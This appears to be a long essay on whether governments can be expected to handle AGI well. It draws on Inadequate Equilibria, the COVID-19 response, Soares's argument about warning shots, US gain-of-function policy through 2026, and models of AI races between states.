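Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) tried to explain when an outsider can expect to know better than an established institution. He began, in the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, with the stock market. An amateur can't predict next month's price of Microsoft shares, because thousands of skilled people are looking for errors in the current price, and anyone who finds one can make a lot of money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. He thought most institutions lack this kind of mechanism. If a central bank or a hospital system makes a mistake, the people who notice it can't profit by correcting it, and those who could correct it may gain nothing by doing so.

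He sorted the causes into three kinds:

- The person who decides is not the person who benefits. A scientist who repeats someone else's study carefully helps patients, but journals and universities give the fame to whoever made the discovery.
- The person who decides can't get trustworthy information. A politician who hears from five hundred people, all claiming to have found something urgent, has no easy way to tell which of them is right.
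- Many people are stuck in a bad arrangement that none of them can leave alone. Economists call an arrangement a Nash equilibrium if each person in it is doing the best they can given what everyone else does. Yudkowsky knew of no standard term for being stuck in one when a better one exists, so he called it an "inferior equilibrium".

His simplest example of the third kind is Craigslist, the classified ads website. Buyers and sellers each go there because the other does, so a better site would start with neither. He thought elections worked similarly. Under the American voting system, a vote for a third candidate is usually wasted, so people vote for whichever of the two leading candidates they dislike less. Journalists treat any unusual proposal as a blunder, so politicians avoid it, which reinforces the impression that it isn't serious.

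The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the book and called its insights on how bureaucracies fail "gold" in his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The book gave rationalists a way to justify their low opinion of governments without assuming that officials were fools or villains. It also suggested that replacing one official with a better one would change little, which makes ordinary lobbying look like a poor use of time.

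But the same reasoning implies that opinion can shift very quickly. Yudkowsky's example was gay marriage, which American politicians avoided for years and then endorsed in a rush after a few had supported it and kept their careers. He thought the silence about AGI had broken in a similar way in 2014, when the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and then said offhand that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". In 2017 Yudkowsky was still meeting AI researchers who worried about AGI but didn't dare say so publicly. A community that believed this account had some reason to speak up, or to find prominent people who would, since each person who did so would make it safer for the next.

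### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example of an outsider knowing better was Japan. He had concluded from economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this had cost the country trillions of dollars of growth. A careful friend asked how he could possibly know. Yudkowsky answered that the bank's governors got no bonus when the economy did well and nobody else could change the money supply, so there was no reason to assume they had got it right. Less than a month later the bank, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that real output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%.

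The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett checked this in February 2023 and reported, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no clear change in trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed below the Bank of Japan's 2% target until 2022, except for a brief jump when the sales tax rose. Barnett did not think the bank had been wrong to create more money, but he objected that Yudkowsky had repeatedly used the episode as proof that he could outjudge experts.

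Sumner replied that "trillions" seemed excessive but that the new policy had probably helped. Unemployment had fallen a long way, share prices had risen on the news, and growth had held up although fewer people were reaching working age. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Another reader argued that because inflation hardly rose, nobody had really tested the policy Yudkowsky wanted.

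The mistake is only weak evidence against the theory, which is that an institution without good incentives *may* be wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have been surprised to find the bank competent. The mistake is a stronger reason to question how confidently people applied the theory, since he had misread even the result he thought vindicated him. He was also not the only outsider who disagreed with the bank. *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* recounts how the American economists Adam Posen and Paul Krugman were already urging the bank to aim for higher inflation in 1998.

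The Bank of Japan changed course because Shinzo Abe put monetary policy in his election platform, won, and pressed the bank until it complied. This happened only after economists had argued for the change for about fifteen years, but an election did fix the problem that Yudkowsky chose to show how institutions get stuck.

### Would elites handle AI well?

In a 2013 LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser asked whether the world's most powerful decision-makers could be trusted to manage the arrival of human-level AI without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. He sketched a case for hope, crediting its structure to Shulman. Visible signs of progress would probably appear before human-level AI arrived. Leaders who saw them would probably act, because AI threatens them and their own countries, whereas climate change mostly threatens other people. Early AIs might then help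 make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser didn't believe that leaders would handle AI well. He thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that there was more than a 10% chance of AI arriving without visible signs, and that any safety measures they took would probably be too weak.

The most optimistic reply noted that governments had built more than ten thousand nuclear weapons and used two, a better record than its writer would have guessed. He expected worries about AI to spread from scientists to politicians' advisers well before AGI was close. Others pointed to Cold War near misses, some of which ended safely because junior officers kept alarming reports from their superiors. One reader thought the incentives were exactly as bad as for climate change, since a developer that holds back bears the whole loss while the world shares the danger. Another feared that rewards,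 trade and law would control AIs of human ability or below quite well, and that this success would persuade leaders to trust methods that would fail against anything smarter. Even able officials could make this mistake by learning from experience.

MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a researcher with a background in mathematics, to look for evidence in history. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* appeared in September 2013. He and Muehlhauser agreed on six features of AGI that a past event should share if it is to tell us much:

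1. It becomes a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience of it when it does.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a hard problem of coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

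The 2008 financial crisis was the most informative case Sinick examined at any length. It hurt most businesses and workers and many people in power, yet they failed to foresee or prevent it. Senior officials had ignored Brooksley Born, a regulator who warned about excessive borrowing. Some risks fell outside every agency's remit, so everyone could assume they were someone else's job. Sinick called the episode a "small but significant challenge" to the idea that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. The comparison with AI was loose, though, because financial crises had happened before, this one threatened hardly anyone's life, and some of the people who caused it received large bonuses.

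He thought climate change was a poor guide because its harms fall mainly on poor people in poor countries and it is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Countries cooperated successfully to eradicate smallpox, which was still killing about two million people a year in 1966 and was gone by 1979. But the disease was thousands of years old, and several countries had already eliminated it on their own, so nobody had to prepare for something new.

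Sinick thought the Cuban missile crisis counted against leaders, even if it had only a 1% chance of becoming a nuclear war, because they had the strongest personal reasons to avoid one and still made many poor decisions. By contrast, governments may have acted surprisingly fast to solve the global problem of ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists raised the alarm in 1974, and governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. A commenter on the elites post suggested that this was because banning these chemicals was fairly cheap, unlike restricting carbon dioxide. AI is closer to carbon dioxide in this respect, since restricting it could mean giving up enormous profits.

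The study gave pessimists only weak evidence, and MIRI was frank about its limits. Sinick based his view of the financial crisis on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and for ozone he had summarised the first hundred pages of another. The institute published after only a few cases to get criticism, and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Readers asked why Sinick had left out the invention of nuclear weapons, which also came from new science, happened in secret, and promised a great advantage to whoever finished first. Muehlhauser later continued to collect relevant passages from audiobooks, but said he was not analysing them.

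### From slow drug approval to AI

The FDA is a poor guide to how governments would handle AGI, although it supplied the most vivid stories about bad government. Its critics complain that it stops companies from selling beneficial products, whereas people who feared AGI mostly worried that nobody would stop companies from building something terrible. An AI agency that worked like the FDA would make developers prove that a system was safe, reject their first answers and take years to decide. Many people in AI safety would have welcomed such an agency. Alexander, the FDA's fiercest critic among them, wrote in 2022 that he would accept a law forcing a few big companies to develop AGI slowly.

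He could hold both views without contradiction. If a bad drug is approved, it kills some of the people who take it, and the agency can withdraw it. If AGI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed, it may kill everyone and leave no one to withdraw it, so years of extra caution could be justified even if the delay did great harm. Someone who thinks that risk is small should apply Tabarrok's argument to AI as well, and count the patients who would die waiting for cures that AI might have found.

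Failures to restrain an industry are better evidence for the pessimists. In the years before 2008, regulators let banks take huge risks while nearly everyone was making money. Critics who consider the FDA too lenient cite its approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which is a similar case because the agency lowered its standards for a product that desperate patients wanted and a company wanted to sell. AI developers would have far more money behind them than most drug companies, and governments would want what they were building.

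The FDA's powers would also fit AI badly in some respects. The agency controls what companies sell in the United States, and an untested drug harms hardly anyone while it sits in a laboratory. In Yudkowsky's view, an AGI could be dangerous before its makers offered it to customers, and one built abroad would be just as dangerous as one built in America.

The FDA became cautious in response to disasters rather than through foresight. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress gave the agency power to keep unsafe new drugs off the market. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress also required proof that a drug works. Officials became afraid of approving the wrong drug because people had died and the public had found someone to blame. An AI regulator set up before any such disaster might not have that fear, and companies and customers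 would press it to grant approval.

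## The pandemic as a test of whether governments learn from disaster

In 2013 MIRI searched history for events that might show how leaders would handle AGI and found only loose comparisons. COVID-19 was a closer one, because it threatened every country at once and preparation made years earlier helped. Leaders also had personal reasons to take it seriously, since in 2020 it put the British prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital. The comparison was imperfect because doctors had long experience with epidemics, while nobody had any with AGI. But that difference made the pandemic look like the easier problem, so a government that failed at it seemed unlikely to cope with AI.

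Rationalists also saw this disaster firsthand, whereas their earlier opinion of government had rested largely on stories from blogs about drug approval. Many were warning each other about the virus in February 2020, when officials and newspapers were still telling people not to worry, and they spent the next two years arguing about tests, masks and vaccines.

### A wasted month and a paused vaccine

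Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) was an early attempt to draw lessons for AI. Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, did AI safety research at DeepMind. "Takeoff" is the community's word for the stage when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The researcher Paul Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People who expected a slow takeoff hoped it would leave time to learn from smaller problems, act on warning signs and agree that the danger was real.

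Krakovna thought governments had all of these opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly missed them. Her clearest example was February 2020, when the warning signs were already there but many countries didn't use the month to stock up on protective equipment and build up testing. In the United States, the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were faulty, and until the end of the month the FDA required hospital laboratories to get its approval before using their own tests. As late as March, some articles called the virus no worse than flu.

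Krakovna marked the post as "fairly speculative", and one reader objected that a virus that spreads worldwide in weeks is more like a fast takeoff than a slow one. She partly agreed, and suggested comparing the response during 2020 with a takeoff lasting months, and the world's readiness before 2020 with a slow one. The objection doesn't affect her complaint about readiness, since experts had been predicting a pandemic for years. However, some governments had learned from earlier outbreaks. SARS hit Taiwan in 2003 and MERS, a related disease, hit South Korea in 2015, and both countries moved quickly to test people and trace their contacts in early 2020. This suggests that governments can learn from disasters, but mainly from those they have suffered themselves.

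Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card player, wrote a weekly pandemic column that many rationalists relied on, and he spent much of it complaining about health agencies. One of his angriest posts was about the CDC and FDA's advice to states on 13 April 2021 to stop giving the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. *An abundance of caution with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine* (Morris and Mukherjee, 2021) reports that six of 6.8 million recipients had developed a rare and severe kind of blood clot, and that one of them had died. Mowshowitz could hardly believe that regulators would do this in the middle of a pandemic over six cases. Several European countries had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine the month before, and he half understood the theory that visible caution would win the public's trust, but he thought it amounted to letting people die in order to look trustworthy.

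Others thought he and like-minded critics were wrong. The Nation's *The FDA Did the Right Thing in Pausing the J&J Vaccine* defended the regulators against what it called Twitter epidemiologists. The agencies wanted time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that the usual treatment for clots could make this kind worse. They lifted the pause after ten days, following a 10–4 vote of the CDC's advisers, and added a warning to the label. NEJM Journal Watch's *The Decision on the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine Surprised Me* (2021) described a doctor's surprise that the agencies hadn't restricted the vaccine to women over 50 and men. The FDA restricted its use in 2022, after more cases.

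Americans could get two other vaccines during the pause, so it probably caused fewer deaths than Mowshowitz feared, though nobody knows how many people it deterred from getting vaccinated at all. The pause fits the older complaint that fear of blame makes the FDA too cautious. The wasted month is a more worrying precedent for AI, because governments did too little about a danger they had been warned about.

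### Soares's argument about warning shots

A warning shot is a visible, limited disaster or near miss that might move governments to act before a larger one. Some people who doubted that arguments alone would persuade officials to take AGI seriously hoped that a warning shot would. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued against this hope in October 2022 in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly to study it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the public debate to 2011, when two bird flu projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) caused an outcry. Supporters say the research helps scientists design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. Critics fear that an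 altered virus will escape.

Soares reasoned as follows:

1. Biological risk is the easier case. Governments often pay for the dangerous research themselves, and he thought little stood behind it except "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Companies have enormous sums riding on AI, and the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe is more abstract.
2. Governments had just had their warning shot, a pandemic that had cost trillions of dollars and, by his count, tens of millions of lives.
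3. People had tried to use it. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risk, as a practice run for AI.
4. Despite "valiant effort", they had achieved approximately nothing. There was no worldwide ban on gain-of-function research or anything comparable, and the US government still funded it while neglecting useful things such as vaccine infrastructure.
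5. Governments should therefore be expected to do even less about AI after a warning shot of the same kind.

The argument requires only that a pandemic should remind everyone how bad a laboratory escape could be. It doesn't depend on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute.

Soares did not think this argument ruled out every hope. A person who believes that AI safety never needed governments can accept all five steps. He also had some sympathy with the reply that effective altruists had worked on pandemics for only a few years and that their advisers would be more senior by the next disaster, though he doubted that good advisers make much difference. But he thought people could no longer rely on a warning shot without explaining why sensible voices would be so much louder in 2041 than in 2021.

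Yudkowsky made a similar point in another 2022 discussion, after someone argued that governments could stop AGI if people seriously tried to persuade them. He challenged campaigners to try getting gain-of-function research banned first. He argued that success at this easier task would give them valuable experience, and that failure would cure "foolish optimists" sooner.

One person asked whether Yudkowsky had ever talked to anyone who had led a successful policy campaign. They also disputed that the task was easier, because the NIH had overseen and funded this kind of biology for decades and didn't like listening to outsiders, whereas no agency had yet claimed authority over AI, and officials kept asking experts what to do about it. Others were gloomier. The United States had suspended funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and lifted the suspension three years later, and a reader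 said that a leading coronavirus laboratory had kept its federal money throughout. One optimist considered a ban almost certain but thought it might take fifty years, about as long as smoking bans took to follow the discovery that cigarettes cause cancer.

### Disputes over the test

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the highest-voted reply to Soares. He argued that a government can be good at one task and bad at another, even if the first is harder. Because COVID-19 was only one example, he still had perhaps a 10% hope that governments would act sensibly on AGI. He asked for the best examples of governments succeeding at something that looked harder than handling the pandemic.

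A commenter called Mau offered nuclear non-proliferation as a counterexample. Many countries had far stronger reasons to want a bomb than anyone had to want gain-of-function research, yet only nine have one. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan answered that the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and could put pressure on their allies. Mau replied that this didn't affect the argument. If non-proliferation was the harder task and governments largely managed it, their failure at the easier task doesn't prove that they will fail at a harder one.

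Mau was right about that, but the example is less reassuring about AI. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk, recalled that Anders Sandberg of FHI had summed up research on bans by saying that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had turned out not to be very useful against a modern army, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Chan thought AGI research was extremely profitable and far more useful than many of the military technologies that governments had failed to ban.

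Other replies questioned whether anyone had seriously tried to influence pandemic policy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Soares what the "valiant effort" had consisted of and got no list of campaigns or policy papers. The forum post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* includes a vague recollection that leading biosecurity people hadn't concentrated on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. Chan had a similar impression from effective altruist conferences, where far more people wanted to work on AI policy than on biological risk. If most of the specialists never tried to get a ban, its absence in 2022 is weak evidence of what they could have achieved.

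President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped the money as the plan shrank into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Someone who had followed the negotiations blamed a lack of public support. Advocates of the funding had good enough contacts in the administration to get it into the plan, but not enough political power to protect it when other interests wanted the money. This counts against Soares's suggestion that officials are simply hard to reason with, because officials had agreed to the proposal. It also counts against the community's preference for quiet advice, because advice had got the money into the plan but nobody had organised voters to keep it there.

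A British policy worker came out of the pandemic with the opposite impression from Soares. They found influencing policy easy, important and neglected, and were disappointed only that more people weren't doing it. This is believable, since British officials did take up ideas from FHI and Cambridge, but those cases mostly involved reports and general resilience plans, which require much less of a government than spending $30 billion or imposing a ban.

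One defender of Soares argued that critics had misread him as saying that governments never do anything right. In the defender's reading, Soares thought AGI was a harder problem than any that governments had managed, so effective altruists would have to get a government to perform better than any had before, and the pandemic was probably their last chance to show they could. This makes the argument more consistent, but it also makes COVID-19 matter less, because someone who already believes that AGI demands an unprecedented performance will be pessimistic even if governments handled the pandemic fairly well.

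### What else a warning shot might change

Several readers thought Soares was testing the wrong institution. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind had hoped a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies that already worried about safety. Thomas Larsen, who agreed with Soares about governments, roughly estimated a less than 10% chance of a warning shot, an 80% chance that one would lead researchers to put much more effort into safety, and a 70% chance that the extra effort would be enough. Multiplied together, these give a less than 5.6% chance that a warning shot would happen and lead to enough safety work. Another reader offered to bet against the 80% estimate.

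The forecaster Eli Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75% but was much less hopeful about its effects. He gave a 50% chance that the community would have a good plan ready, 35% that it would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would then turn a catastrophe into a good outcome. The product of all four is about 0.66%, which he considered quite high for a single way of reducing AI risk. Both sets of numbers are quick guesses. But Lifland saw a 50% chance that the community would have no good plan, and a practical reply to Soares may be that people can write plans before a disaster.

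A more basic objection was that most people didn't blame the pandemic on an industry. Some pessimists had argued that if millions of deaths from COVID-19 didn't make governments prepare for pandemics, millions of deaths from AI wouldn't make them regulate AI. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a 2022 LessWrong post, responds with the example of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody could show that the accident had killed anyone, but activists used it to get rules so strict that new plants were no longer worth building. The post argues that the public could blame the nuclear industry for the accident, whereas most people saw the pandemic as a natural event. It predicts that politicians would compete to punish an AI company that visibly caused a disaster.

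This account exaggerates the accident's effect, because American utilities had cancelled many reactors before 1979. Readers doubted that the culprit in an AI disaster would be so obvious. One imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city and experts arguing for a year about whether an AI, a human hacker or thieves were responsible. Others feared that Congress would accidentally ban useful safety work, or that research would move abroad. But the idea about blame is useful because it predicts that governments will respond strongly to some disasters and hardly at all to others, and later events gave it some support.

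### The vaccines

Any fair judgment of governments in the pandemic has to include the vaccines. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. The fastest vaccine before then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government promised billions of dollars for doses before anyone knew whether they would work, so that manufacturers could build up production during the trials. Galewitz (2021), in *The J&J COVID vaccine pause*, called the resulting vaccine rollout the largest in America in decades.

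Critics replied that regulators could have moved even faster. Still, the government that could not supply a working test in February had helped produce several working vaccines within about a year. Kokotajlo's claim that competence varies from task to task is therefore true even within one government's response to one disaster.

But Warp Speed succeeded at getting something built. Nearly everyone wanted a vaccine, and companies earned a great deal by making one. A government that wanted to fund a crash programme of AI safety research could copy Warp Speed fairly directly. Restraining AI companies would instead cost the industry money, and the success of the vaccine programme is no evidence that a government would do that.

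The AI researcher Richard Ngo drew a different lesson in an exchange with Yudkowsky. He thought the pandemic had also shown how wary people are of new technology, including vaccines, and that the same wariness might slow AI. A reader objected that a world so afraid of new technology wouldn't have gain-of-function research. Ngo agreed that rational opponents of technology would have made banning that research a priority, but said that real opponents are less rational and stop some useful things while missing dangerous ones.

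### The ban on federal money for gain-of-function research

American controls were indeed weak when Soares wrote. The same month, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that since 2017 agencies had been supposed to flag grant applications for experiments that might cause a new pandemic. They could then refuse the money or demand extra precautions. Critics complained that the agencies did this largely in secret and ignored research that the government didn't fund.

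The Biden administration published stricter rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science report posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, attributes them to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. So governments had not entirely ignored the warning, though they took four years to respond. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

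His order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), went much further. It required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and in other countries with poor oversight, and to suspend it at home until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write that policy and 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal money, including a proposal for new laws if needed. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

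Within two days, the NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and told researchers to look for it in their existing projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the US government had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

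The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late. It bans federal funding for any experiment with a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or treatment, widening the range of species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The earlier suspensions continue until the guidance and the review body are in place.

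Scientists were divided. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long campaigned for tighter controls, said the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a Science report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the main American society of microbiologists warned the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

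The push for the ban came largely from politicians who blamed the pandemic on laboratories. In his order, Trump blamed the Biden administration for funding research in China and presented COVID-19 as proof of the danger. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* objected that he was relying on an unproven account of the virus's origin. When HHS, the federal health department, announced the final policy, it credited the president's commitment. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the NIH said the policy fulfilled a pledge made at his confirmation hearing. Neither the order nor the HHS statement credits any outside campaign. Scientists such as Lipsitch had been making the case for years, but the ban came after many voters and politicians had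 found someone to blame, much as the argument from Three Mile Island would predict.

### Whether the ban answers Soares

The ban undermines the fourth step of Soares's argument. He had concluded that a pandemic could not get the US government to stop paying for gain-of-function research, but less than four years later the government adopted a policy of ending that funding. He may have judged too soon, since he had given biosecurity less than two years. In the debate over his post, someone who worked on reforming institutions said that activists outside effective altruism expect a major reform to take six to ten years, and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures that helped give Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, the power to negotiate drug prices.

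Soares could fairly answer that he had asked for more than this. He wanted a worldwide ban or some equally impressive cooperation, but the United States has only invited other countries to follow its policy. A later president can withdraw the policy as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's. Suspending tuberculosis research to prevent pandemics also falls short of the careful response he thought AI would require. If AI is advancing as quickly as many in the community believe, a government that takes six years to act on a warning may act too late.

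The biggest difference from AI is who pays for the work. Washington could stop much of this research without a vote in Congress by refusing to fund it. Private companies pay for the most advanced AI, so restraining them would take a law or some other power over private business. American pathogen policy has made the least progress on that problem. In May 2025, Trump asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. The new policy came fourteen months later. It acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require legislation, and it left private funding to a working group.

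## The fear that alerting governments would start a race between states

People who expect governments to ignore or mishandle AGI will think lobbying is a waste of time. Some people in the early community feared instead that lobbying would work too well, and that officials would realize how powerful AGI could be and order someone to build it. Both worries can be right, because a government that regulates drugs badly can still build things quickly, as the Covid-19 vaccines showed. Carrick Flynn remarked in 2017 that races are easier to start than to stop, so the mistake of starting one would also be hard to undo.

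### How a warning could turn into a race

The argument runs through five steps:

1. Officials hear from people they trust that the first country to have AGI would gain a decisive advantage over all the others.
2. They believe what they hear about power and discount what they hear about danger.
3. They fund a national project and keep it secret.
4. Rival states find out, or guess, and start projects of their own.
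5. Each project cuts its safety work in order to finish first.

The first step is what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called an attention hazard. Pointing to an idea can make it more dangerous even if it is already public, because a person looking for a powerful weapon has countless possibilities to search through. If a country talks constantly about defending itself against viruses, its enemies learn that viruses are worth investigating. Warning governments about AGI could be dangerous in the same way, even though anyone could read about it in a bestseller. Ministers hear about many technologies, and a delegation of eminent scientists would tell them which one to take seriously.

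Bostrom listed ways that true information can do harm without weighing them against the benefits, and he did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire by drawing attention to its value. He also liked to believe that studying catastrophic risks does more good than harm.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone expected superintelligence soon. If prestigious scientists came to think it was close, the agencies would probably start watching the people involved, and a state could quickly nationalise any project that made enough progress. If political leaders also came to believe in the risk, they might regulate civilian work or outlaw it. The sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes the full passage in a blog post, *Nick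 Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (2023).

Bostrom thus expected that leaders who think superintelligence is near will want to control it, while those who think it is dangerous may want to stop it. A safety advocate wants to convince them of the danger but can hardly do so without also convincing them that superintelligence is near. Carrigan thought the passage politically naive, above all because Bostrom assumed that technology firms did not already have ties to the security agencies. Governments have been slower to act than Bostrom expected. By the early 2020s several companies said openly that they were building AGI, and no state had nationalised any of them.

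Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Officials might believe that AI will be powerful but not that it is dangerous, because the claim about power resembles what they hear about every new weapon, while the claim about danger rests on an unfamiliar argument about an AI's goals. Or they might believe both claims and race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

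Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this would be a mistake even if the officials' assumptions were right. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have good reason to attack the project before it finishes. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. If they did keep control, they would have enough power to destroy the democracy they meant to protect. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint, provided they could trust each other.

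If that is right, the remedy for a half-understood warning is a fuller one. But a minister might stop listening and involve the defence ministry before an advocate had finished explaining, and people who practised restraint were not willing to take that risk.

### The letter to Roosevelt

The usual precedent is the letter that Leo Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. In it, they told President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee. Less than six years later, the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. By then Szilard had lost any influence over the weapon. In July 1945 he had organised a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender,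 but President Truman probably never saw it.

The rivals behaved much as the argument predicts. In 1942 Germany, whose programme had frightened Szilard, gave up on building a bomb before the war ended, but the Americans carried on. That April a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin urging him to start a project. He had noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and concluded that the work had become secret. Szilard had campaigned for that silence, but it helped to alert another state, as Bostrom's remark about clumsy suppression would suggest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

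As evidence about AI advocacy, though, the letter has the same weakness it had in Yudkowsky's 2013 argument with Karnofsky. It asked for faster uranium research, out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, rather than for restraint.

The letter's effect is also unclear. Roosevelt's committee began with a grant of about $6,000, and the crash programme came only after British scientists had worked out in 1941 that a bomb needed a manageable amount of uranium. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that people dismissed the bomb as remote and mocked Szilard's appeals for secrecy until experimental results convinced most scientists and the government took over. He expected the same to happen with AGI as AI systems became more impressive. The investor Ian Hogarth had made a similar argument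 in *AI Nationalism* in June 2018, attributing the instability he expected between states to the speed of progress in machine learning.

On this reading, states respond to results, and a few worried people can do little to hurry or delay them. One LessWrong commenter drew a more cautious lesson from 1939. He thought it might be fortunate that most eminent experts did not yet believe AI was dangerous, because if they did, states would predictably respond by accelerating. The disagreement is mainly about timing. If governments were going to be impressed by AI by about 2025 whatever anyone said, a warning in 2015 risked at most ten extra years of racing, and it might have given them ten years to prepare.

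### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice*, a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), is the community's best-known attempt to study the last step mathematically. It models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

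A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range up to *µ*, and a larger *µ* makes skill matter more compared with recklessness. Abandoning all safety adds only 1 to a team's score, so when *µ* is 10, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in the teams' choices of safety level.

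If two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, the formula for safety gives *µ*/(*en*) = 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. The teams stop there because neither would benefit from cutting safety slightly further. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth 0.75 more to it than losing, so it would gain about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut would make disaster 0.01 more likely, an expected loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain.

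If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's, safety becomes *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *x*/2. Weak teams take more risks than strong ones, and the average chance of disaster doubles to 50%.

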